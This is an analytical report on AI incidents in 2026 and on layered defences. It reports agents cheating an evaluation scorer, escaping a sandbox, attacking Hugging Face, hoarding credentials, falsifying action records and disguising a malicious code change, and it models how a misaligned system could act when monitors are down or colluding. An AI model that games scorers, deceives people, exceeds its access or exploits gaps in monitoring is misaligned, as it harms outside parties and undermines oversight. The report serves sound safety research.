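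OpenAI had deliberately left out other layers. It had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, because the test was meant to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that tell its commercial models to stay within bounds, and without the automatic reviewer that checks risky commands. OpenAI says that it later ran this reviewer on the records, and that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

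Ordinary training on tasks had made the problem worse, because it sometimes rewarded agents for going beyond what they were allowed to do. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one of the research model's training runs and found that this sort of probing had become more common as the run went on.

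### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal answer keys. OpenAI's report describes the same attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Acting on either motive would be cheating, but METR's account fits the record better. The agents already had their flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

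Little in the record suggests that the agents wanted Hugging Face's machines for anything beyond the test. The agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments hoped that those machines might be connected to the ones running ExploitGym, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. After Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent considered making itself a new key, found that it couldn't, and decided to wait. Another reported the loss to the board. Several agents crashed their own runs in experiments for the group's benefit, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for survival, the first item on Bostrom's list.

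The agents did repeatedly acquire access as a means, though. To get a better internet connection, they took over a machine that another company's customer was renting. They also created administrator accounts and built shared tools. This is an example of what Thorstad calls goal pursuit, since agents with a narrow aim sought general-purpose resources because they were useful. It is not catastrophic goal pursuit, because nobody has found a sign that the agents would have given up anything important, or seriously harmed anyone, to keep those resources.

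METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because the research would help their peers. Thorstad was somewhat reassured that GPT-4o could explain why giving people cancer would be wrong. The agents in July could also explain what was wrong with their conduct, but this made little difference to what most of them did.

At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed to fake an entry. In the cases METR saw, the agents always reasoned about the automated scorer and never about deceiving people. But in one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description, which would have misled any employee who read it.

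These findings about motive are weaker than the findings about events. The investigators had about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read nearly all of them. It often interpreted the agents' records in their favour, so it may have made their reasoning look more innocent than it was. METR had already criticised the poor judgement of AI agents at such work in its Frontier Risk Report in May. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They found no wider ambition, but they could have missed one.

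Even if the agents were not seeking power, the incident bears on the strength of the protections. An agent that oversteps to finish its task is very different from one that aims to disempower people, but the containment failed either way. The last section's example allowed at most one failure in 1,000 cases, even with strong evidence about the system's aims. In July, agents that were trying to get a good mark got past OpenAI's containment. The company has since rebuilt much of it, so any claim that the new version has a low failure rate will need evidence gathered since then.

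### Three smaller cases

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). These breaches are weaker evidence about the models' aims. If a company tells a system to attack a practice target but accidentally connects it to real ones, the system may break into a stranger's computer while doing roughly what it was told.

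The OpenAI agent that got past its isolation on 20 September, described in the first section, was training on search tasks, so nobody had asked it to break into anything. Monitors caught it far sooner than they had caught the agents in July. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. For the argument about power-seeking, the first fault is more troubling, because the model was misleading people rather than a scorer. The case is also the clearest success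 for a layer of defence, since evaluation found both faults before the public had the model.

| Case | Unintended? | More access or resources? | Power wanted beyond the task? | Did a layer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Yes | Yes, at OpenAI, Hugging Face and elsewhere | No sign of it | None of OpenAI's did. Hugging Face cut off the last agents. |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Yes | Yes, inside three organisations | Not known | Not before the breaches |
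| Search agent, 20 September | Yes | Slightly | No sign of it | Monitoring and response, after two and a half hours |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Sometimes, through outside tools | No sign of it | Evaluation, before release |

The answers about access are rather bleak, but those about power beyond the task are rather reassuring. People who disagree about the incidents mostly disagree about which answers are better evidence about the next generation of systems.

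### Christiano's reading

Paul Christiano helped to invent the training method behind modern chatbots, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, speaking only for himself. According to a summary by the podcast 80,000 Hours, which published the lectures, he thinks the July incident took almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. In that summary, he says two main escalations were missing, because the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

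The likeness in methods is real. The agents found one another, organised, escaped, gathered privileges, tried to falsify the evidence and ended up in control of the machines that ran their own evaluation. But Thorstad and Gallow doubt that the two missing steps would ever happen, so the likeness alone is not enough to settle the argument.

Christiano offers a reason to expect the missing steps. He thinks present methods produce systems that want high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) quotes his warning that future agents "may end up treating humans as another obstacle" and would then look for ways around them. The first escalation, from cheating to deceiving people, requires only that an agent wants a high score and expects a particular engineer to shut down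 its scheme. It then has a motive to hide the scheme from that engineer. The second escalation, from deceiving people to seeking power over them, is much larger. A system might deceive an engineer many times without ever wanting to run a country, unless its goals gave it a reason to.

Paul Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but he says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any particular number. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he described the harms so far as "very small-scale" and said that they might become irreversible with very powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called July a major warning shot, and possibly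 the last.

### The case for bad security and bad tests

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal see no sign that the agents acted of their own volition. Both have spent much of their careers arguing against environmental claims that technology leads to catastrophe. They say training rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous budgets and a poorly secured sandbox, and switched off its standard safeguards. The writers compare such episodes to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to see where it breaks. They say there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in any commercially released model with reasonable safeguards, and they worry that talk of rogue machines distracts from what people will do with these tools.

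Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, gives this view some support. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do. OpenAI leans the same way, blaming a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also reports from preliminary experiments that its commercial set-up and instructions can cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the agents had been determined to gain power, changing the set-up and instructions should not have made so much difference, unless the agents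 had learned when to hide that aim.

But a hundredfold cut is less reassuring in a run of this size. As a rough estimate, it would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and in July a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

The sceptical account also does not fit some of the history. The Breakthrough Journal article says that every prominent incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits. But the September agent was training on searches, and the first notes in the package store came from agents with tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet. The combination of factors in July may have been rare, but several of them had been appearing for two months. Even in a test, the risk is supposed to fall on those running it, not on an outside company.

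The authors call the concept of misalignment incoherent because people apply the word both to a model that follows an order to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks into a website against orders. In this report's terms, the first is misuse and only the second is misalignment. Once the two are separated, the authors' explanation of what happened in July is close to Christiano's. They and Christiano both say that training rewarded cheating and that the agents carried the habit into a new setting, but they disagree about whether better tasks and tighter security would be enough to deal with it.

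### Observations that would separate the readings

A developer could start by fixing the test conditions that the sceptics blame. It would give the same models solvable tasks, ordinary budgets and their normal instructions, then gradually make the tasks harder. If bad test design was the main cause, overreach should nearly disappear and not return, even in kinds of work where nobody had thought to fix the conditions. If Christiano is right, overreach should return in new forms as the work gets harder, and some of them should be more difficult to spot.

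That would show how ingrained the habit of cheating is, but not whether a system wants power for anything else. To test that, one could give an agent access that its present task doesn't require, such as a key to another team's machines, and see whether it keeps the key when the task is over. In July, agents hoarded credentials, but nearly always with the scorer as their target, so they may have wanted power only for cheating or for other purposes too.

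The most informative cases would be those in which a person obstructs an agent. When Hugging Face's staff shut the agents out, the agents whose reasoning METR quotes mostly waited or told the others. This is only weak evidence against the darker reading, because by then they could do little else. An agent that let a person revoke its access when it could easily have blocked or misled them would be better evidence for the sceptics. An agent that deceived its supervisors during routine work, with no impossible task to explain the deception, would have made the first of Christiano's two escalations.

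In late November, Business Standard relayed a report by the news site Axios that cited unnamed sources as saying some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving human monitors misleading explanations. Without the records, outsiders can't tell whether those models were hiding something or just explaining themselves badly, as people and language models often do.

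METR has asked for investigations that could settle such points. The Decoder reports that METR's questions include whether an agent took active steps to deceive people, whether it would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught it to behave this way. METR's inquiry into what happened in July looked for concealment, but the terms agreed with OpenAI excluded whether the agents were willing to do worse and how their behaviour arose in training. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

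## When several layers are safer than one

The value of layered defences depends on how often several layers fail in the same case. In July 2026, OpenAI's containment and monitoring both failed, but in September monitoring caught an agent after containment had failed.

### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose a harmful act gets through only if all five layers of a stack fail, and each layer fails in 10 per cent of cases. If the layers are *independent*, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the chance that the others fail, we can multiply the five probabilities. All five would then fail together in only 1 in 100,000 cases, even though each layer is weak. Dung and Mai compare ten such layers, which would fail together once in ten billion cases, with a single technique that fails once in a hundred.

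But if all ten layers fail in exactly the same cases, they fail together 10 per cent of the time, and nine of them are useless. Real stacks lie somewhere between these extremes. For two layers with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂,

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ, the *correlation*, is 0 if the layers are independent and positive if they tend to fail together. If each layer fails 10 per cent of the time, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.4 therefore gives 0.01 + 0.036 = 0.046, so the layers fail together in 4.6 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent. Once one layer has failed, the other fails nearly half the time.

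The same correlation between failures raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the layers are more reliable. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in a million. With a correlation of 0.1, they would fail together about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

Layers can be correlated even if they don't influence each other. Imagine two monitors that share no information. One harmful act in ten is hard to detect. Each monitor misses two thirds of the hard ones but fewer than 4 per cent of the easy ones, so it misses 10 per cent overall. 44 per cent of the hard ones and almost none of the easy ones get past both monitors. Together these make up 4.6 per cent of all harmful acts, the same share as with a correlation of 0.4. Asking a separate team to build the second monitor would help only if different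 acts were hard for that monitor to detect.

Failures can also be negatively correlated, when one layer is strong where the other is weak. Two layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time might then never fail together, so a developer gains most by adding a layer that catches what its existing layers miss.

### One cause, many failures

In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines still provided ample thrust, and the aircraft had three hydraulic systems to work its controls, each with its own pumps and fluid. Shrapnel from the engine cut all three, a failure the aviation industry had considered impossible.

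We can illustrate the effect of such a common cause by adding a 2 per cent chance of an event that disables all five layers. When the event doesn't happen, each layer still fails independently 10 per cent of the time.

| Number of layers | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.001% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.000% |

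With five layers, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so adding five more would barely reduce it. Halving the chance of the common cause would halve the risk. But someone who tested a single layer might not notice anything unusual, because it would fail 11.8 per cent of the time instead of 10.

Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, writes in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (2025) that no amount of redundancy can make total failure less likely than failure from a common cause, one that disables every copy of a component. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and spacecraft often estimate this effect with the *beta-factor model*, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, called beta, comes from common causes. According to Jones, that share is typically a tenth. If beta is a tenth and each component fails once in 100 uses, two components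 fail together about once in 925 uses and three about once in 1,000. Further copies hardly improve on that, which fits Jones's observation that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little.

The one-tenth figure is for physical equipment, and applying it to protections against AI would be a guess. The remedies are easier to apply. Jones recommends using components with different technologies and makers, separating subsystems, and avoiding shared power, control or location. AI developers often fall short of this. The monitor may be closely related to the model it watches, and in July a single shared package store let agents reach both one another and the internet.

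### Which failure rate to multiply

These calculations must use the rates that apply to a capable misaligned system. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 cases of rule-breaking by AI agents, of which 990 are careless and ten are deliberate and well hidden. If it catches all the careless cases and none of the deliberate ones, its detection rate is 99 per cent, but it offers no protection against a system that deliberately breaks rules and hides it. Developers see far more carelessness than concealment, so their average detection rates mostly reflect how well they catch careless rule-breaking.

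There is a way of combining layers that doesn't assume independence:

P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed)

and so on for further layers. This is always correct, but the later factors are harder to measure. Suppose alignment training fails and leaves the pharmacy agent with an unintended aim that its graders didn't notice. The developer's tests then have to find a fault that has already escaped one set of judges. If they miss it too, the monitors have to watch an agent that has looked good both to the graders and to the testers. A layer's failure rate on a random sample of models will therefore often be lower than its failure rate on the models that actually reach it.

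### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having several people write the same program separately. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, the system could be reliable even if each version were rather unreliable. One enthusiast suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

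Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same carefully checked specification and agreed not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, different for every student, before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a program that had been tested several million times in earlier work.

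Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Shared failures often involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, others forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

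Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes peculiar to one program and leave those that come from common misconceptions. This second possibility should worry AI developers more, because when OpenAI turns observed failures into tests and retrains its models, it may likewise remove the faults that are easy to find and keep those that all its layers miss.

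The second program still helped a great deal. The published counts work out to an average of 702 failures per program and 13 joint failures per pair, so adding a second program made failure about 54 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed together on fewer than one input on average, making failure about 1,900 times rarer. A correlation of only about 0.02 between the programs' failures is enough to produce that gap.

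Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment had limits. It used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, although the student with the most experience of such systems also made several of the shared mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccuracy. The original paper concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, and that engineers should postpone using it where lives were at stake until they had more evidence.

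Evidence that layers fail independently is hard to get. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. People multiply failure rates because they can't run a system long enough to observe failures that occur once in a billion hours. But to confirm that two versions of a program are independent at that level, they would have to observe joint failures that are just as rare.

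The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, because language models have made them cheap to write. Twenty versions from one model might share the same mistakes, and twenty monitors built from it might miss the same things. Disagreement between versions can still be useful, even when nobody knows which is right. Swedish railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed. An AI developer could similarly pause an agent whenever two monitors disagreed, though this would cause some false alarms.

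### When more protection makes people careless

The layers of an AI company's defences include people who know about one another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gave three reasons why extra protection can backfire.

An added component may make a system less safe if its failure can disable the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's hypothetical example of an aircraft on which 40 per cent of engine failures cause an explosion or fire that disables the other engines. Suppose that each engine has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a flight, which is an absurdly high figure. An aircraft with one engine then loses all power on 10 per cent of flights, one with two engines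 on 8.2 per cent, and one with three on 11.5 per cent, so three engines are more dangerous than one. Boeing used an analysis of this type when it chose two engines for the 777.

The equivalent for AI would be a protection that needs wide access to work. A monitoring system that can read and shut down every machine in a company is valuable, but an agent that took control of it would gain all that access at once.

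Sagan's second reason is *social shirking*, where people take less care because they expect others to catch problems. A safety reviewer might approve a doubtful model because a team will be monitoring it, while the monitoring team assumes that the reviewer would have rejected a dangerous one. A calculation borrowed from mechanical engineering leaves out this effect because it doesn't occur in aircraft engines.

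People may also respond to extra protection by taking more risks. On the space shuttle *Challenger*, the joint that failed had two rubber seals, the second meant to hold if the first leaked. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster had wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after an official reminded them of the backup seal, but the cold had made both seals less resilient. Sagan sees this as overcompensation for redundancy. Others blame pressure to launch on time, or rules that had led NASA to accept growing risks. An AI company that introduced a new monitor might likewise give its agents access to more systems. If the monitor halved the risk from each task but the company doubled its agents' tasks, the total risk would stay the same.

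Sagan shows that these things can happen, but not how often or how strongly. In a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the nuclear-security specialist Bunn (2004) pointed out that nobody had published data on the size of the effects. Sagan's model of shirking subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added, so a force of six was useless. When Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added, the force was much more effective and never collapsed. He also thought that adding guards could make each one more effective. Guards who might run away if they expected to lose may fight if they have enough colleagues, and a larger force can require two people to be present for every critical task. A traitor who would be disastrous in a force of five may also make little difference in a force of twenty.

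Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's ideas on a computer in *How a System Backfires* and found that traitors could make extra guards counterproductive and that shirking made matters worse. Risk-taking did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to traitors. Since the simulation was built from Sagan's assumptions, it can't show that they are true. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan kept the capacity to supervise guards fixed while the number of guards grew, which made it easier for infiltrators to get in. That condition matters for AI because a company could add thousands of AI monitors and still have only a few people able to check whether those monitors were trustworthy.

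### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai made the first dedicated attempt to ask which alignment techniques fail under the same conditions, and published it in a peer-reviewed conference volume in July 2026. They examined seven techniques:

- *Human feedback* rewards a system for answers that people rate highly.
- *AI feedback* lets another AI system do the rating, following written principles.
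- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system, in the hope that the student will outdo its teacher.
- *Debate* has two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and rewards the winner.
- *Representation engineering* finds patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.
- *Scientist AI* is the proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
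- *Iterated amplification* has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

For each technique, they asked whether each of seven conditions would create a real chance of failure. The two authors based their answers on published research and on reasoning about how the techniques work, and ran no experiments. In the table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable to the condition.

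| Technique | Developers won't pay the cost | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deceptive alignment | Collusion between systems | Emergent misalignment | Judging is as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
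| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated areas. *Dangerous generalisation* refers to systems that learn to behave well in training but not in new situations.

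AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows. Human feedback differs only in that people do the rating, so there is no second AI system to collude with. All three fit easily into how companies already train models, which is also why they fail together. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these problems, but they would probably be expensive or yield less capable systems. Debate and representation engineering may be the best pairing, since the only weakness they clearly share is dangerous generalisation. However, nobody has yet built debate into a leading general-purpose system, so this pairing remains mostly theoretical.

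The text and the table disagree in some places, in both the 2025 preprint and the published version. The text says that systems working on separate subtasks under iterated amplification may deceive or collude, but the table marks the technique as free of both problems. The text also counts capability as a failure mode for Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark. The closing discussion says that representation engineering is vulnerable only to deceptive alignment, but the table and the detailed analysis also list dangerous generalisation. If the detailed text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two and is no longer among the techniques with the fewest, but the finding about the three widely compatible techniques still holds.

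We can't put the table's entries into the formula for joint failure, because a "yes" means a non-negligible chance of failure, which could be 5 or 95 per cent. Some of the seven conditions may also be much more likely than others, so two techniques that share six unlikely weaknesses could be safer together than two that share one likely weakness. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory and their list of conditions incomplete.

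Their advice to favour techniques that fail in different conditions still makes sense. Suppose a developer has one layer that fails 10 per cent of the time. It could add a layer that fails 5 per cent of the time but whose failures have a correlation of 0.4 with the first layer's, or an independent layer that fails 20 per cent of the time. Both layers would fail together 3.1 per cent of the time with the correlated addition and 2 per cent of the time with the independent one, so the less reliable addition is safer.

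The study also leaves out monitoring and evaluation, so it compares only ways of building the first layer of a stack like OpenAI's. The other layers are probably less alike. A deceptively aligned system might pass both its training and its tests by behaving well, but a disconnected network cable works however the system behaves. A sudden jump in capability would be a more serious common cause of failure. Graders might no longer be able to judge the system's work, monitors might no longer be able to follow it, and the sandbox might have flaws that only the new system could find.

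### An opponent that chooses its moment

So far, every joint failure has been a coincidence, but a misaligned system trying to get past its protections could look for cases where they fail together. Bunn makes a similar point about nuclear sites, which are harder to guard against intelligent attackers than against accidents because attackers may think of something the designers did not.

The two monitors in the earlier example both miss 4.6 per cent of harmful acts. A system that could recognise the hard cases and acted only in those would get past both monitors 44 per cent of the time. The monitors' average performance would then understate the risk, even though the monitors were no worse than before.

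An agent could exploit gaps in monitoring even if the monitors fail independently. If each of two monitors is out of service for one hour in a hundred, at random and independently, both will be out for one hour in 10,000, or roughly one hour every fourteen months. An accident would go unnoticed only if it happened during that hour, but an agent that could see whether the monitors were running could wait for that hour to act.

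### What the system knows

One reply is that the system won't know enough about its protections to find these openings. If it can't tell the hard cases from the easy ones, its chance of getting past both monitors falls back to 4.6 per cent. This holds as long as the system can't find descriptions of the protections in its training data or while it works, and can't learn about them through harmless-looking trials. Changing the protections frequently also helps, because what the system knows about them goes out of date.

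The reply is weaker for more capable systems, which can infer more from a few clues. It is also weaker for models deployed internally, which may work on the code that implements the protections. Systems that collude can pool what each has found, and in July the agents did this on a message board within hours. A deceptively aligned system might do honest work for months, giving nobody reason to suspect it, while it noticed which of its actions drew attention.

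Ignorance doesn't always deter an attempt, either. The July agents broke into Hugging Face largely because they didn't know how the scorer worked. Developers who keep their protections secret from AI systems may also hide them from outside experts who could find the flaws.

### The risk of getting caught

Another reply is that a system can't search for openings for free, because every attempt might expose it. Suppose each attempt has a probability s of success and a probability d that people catch the system and stop it for good. Otherwise nothing happens and it can try again. The chance that it ever succeeds is

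P(eventual success) = s / (s + d)

however many times it tries. With s at 1 per cent and d at 20 per cent, this is 4.8 per cent. Without any detection, a system with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed for certain. Detection is therefore valuable even when it misses most attempts, though to keep eventual success below 1 in 100,000, each attempt would have to be about 100,000 times as likely to end in capture as in success.

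The risk of capture can also prevent attempts, but only if the system cares about what it would lose. An agent that wants to complete a long project has a reason not to risk a shutdown, but one that cares only about its present task may not. Some of the July agents knowingly ruined their own runs to help the others. When colluding systems divide the work like this, the group may lose very little if one of them is captured. If the monitors are AI systems, collusion could also lower d directly, because a monitor might decline to raise the alarm.

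The formula assumes that every attempt has the same odds. A more capable system could hide its attempts better or need fewer steps to succeed. A deceptively aligned one could wait until success was much more likely than capture, so a long period without incidents doesn't show that the protections are working. The reply is strongest if a system has to take many visible steps before it can do serious harm. If each step had an independent 10 per cent chance of being detected, a system would get through 20 steps unnoticed only 12 per cent of the time.

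Even if an agent eventually escapes a sandbox, the sandbox may force it to make many noisy attempts first, which gives monitors more chances to detect it. Multiplying the layers' failure rates does not account for this benefit.

### Time to respond

Detection reduces the risk only if people then do something effective. Bunn describes security as detecting, delaying and defeating an attacker. Even the best guards are useless if they arrive after the attacker has finished. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run on 20 September. If the system had been intent on harm, some other barrier would have had to hold for that long.

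If only a quarter of detections led to an effective response, the 4.8 per cent in the example would rise to 16.7 per cent. The early warnings about OpenAI's package store did not lead to an effective response in time. A response works when people understand the alarm, have the authority and the will to stop valuable work, and fix the cause as well as the breach they noticed.

More capable systems could act faster than people can investigate. Collusion is a particular problem if people rely on other AI systems to investigate an alarm or repair the damage. If a developer retrains a deceptively aligned system until the bad behaviour disappears, it may not know whether the system has lost the aim behind it or learned to hide it. Dung and Mai raise this concern about representation engineering, which might train systems to deceive more effectively when developers combine it with further training.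 They also recommend keeping alternative techniques in reserve. A developer that found its usual training was producing systems that resisted shutdown could then switch to another method.

The strength of all three replies depends on the opponent. Regulators of American nuclear sites define a *design basis threat*, the number and abilities of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. Bunn observes that a force able to stop three well-trained attackers may be hopeless against ten, so "90 per cent effective" means little unless the attackers are specified. When giving failure rates, an AI developer could similarly state how capable it assumes the system is, how much the system knows about the protections, and whether it can cooperate with others. The developer would need fresh evidence for those rates whenever it trained a system that exceeded this description.

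## What evaluations and monitoring can show

To estimate how often its layers of defence fail, a developer can test a system before release and monitor it afterwards. Both methods are good at finding faults, but showing that faults are rare is much harder, even for a system that does not conceal its behaviour.

### Three million clean trials

Suppose an agent completes n test tasks and never misbehaves. If it has a chance p of misbehaving on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can reject any value of p that would make the record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, of about

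p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Three hundred clean trials therefore support a bound of 1 per cent. A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean trials, and a bound of one in a million takes three million.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes a test by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research job that involved labelling data. Astra never falsified a label in the 20,000 runs where the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do. This result only supports an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on the rate of falsification, which is 15 times too weak for a claim of 1 in 100,000.

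The bound also applies only to that job, and only if the trials are representative, meaning that testers draw them from the same mix of situations the system will meet in use. If one real task in 50,000 contains a combination of circumstances that triggers misbehaviour, and no test includes that combination, running more of the same tests will not reveal the problem.

Testers often choose unrepresentative cases on purpose. This finds faults efficiently, but the results don't measure real-world failure rates. OpenAI, for example, builds some tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't reflect ordinary use. Tests can also be too narrow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Sheahan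 (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures will appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

The formula also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so missing half of them doubles the number of trials needed for the same bound. If graders never notice a certain kind of failure, no number of trials can put an upper limit on how common it is.

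### What software engineers already knew

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone worried about AI agents. Civil aircraft have to meet a famous requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That sounds excessive, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a period of perfect working should reassure someone who begins with no opinion about a program. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

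t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it would need to have run for a billion already, which is about 114,000 years. Someone who tests a system for only 1,000 hours can conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million without failure only if they almost believed that before testing began.

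A company's record of safe models is limited evidence that its next model will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its attempts. An observer who started out ignorant should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh would still have about an 8 per cent chance of being unsafe. They thought even this was probably optimistic, since a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way. AI developers intend each new model to differ from earlier ones by being more capable.

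Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the common faults turn up first. After 40 failures in one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program must come partly from new tests. Retraining a neural network to remove one unwanted behaviour may likewise alter unrelated behaviour.

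In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to wait to see a single failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait would be more than a million years if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli allowed that a system may be testable to this standard in one case, when it rarely receives inputs in operation and testers can run it much faster than real time.

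AI developers can partly use that exception. They can realistically run three million short questions, but three million week-long agent tasks would take about 57,000 years of running time, or nearly six years with 10,000 agents working at once. Judging the results at ten minutes per record would also take 250 people a year. An AI grader would be much faster, but the developer would need to know what it misses.

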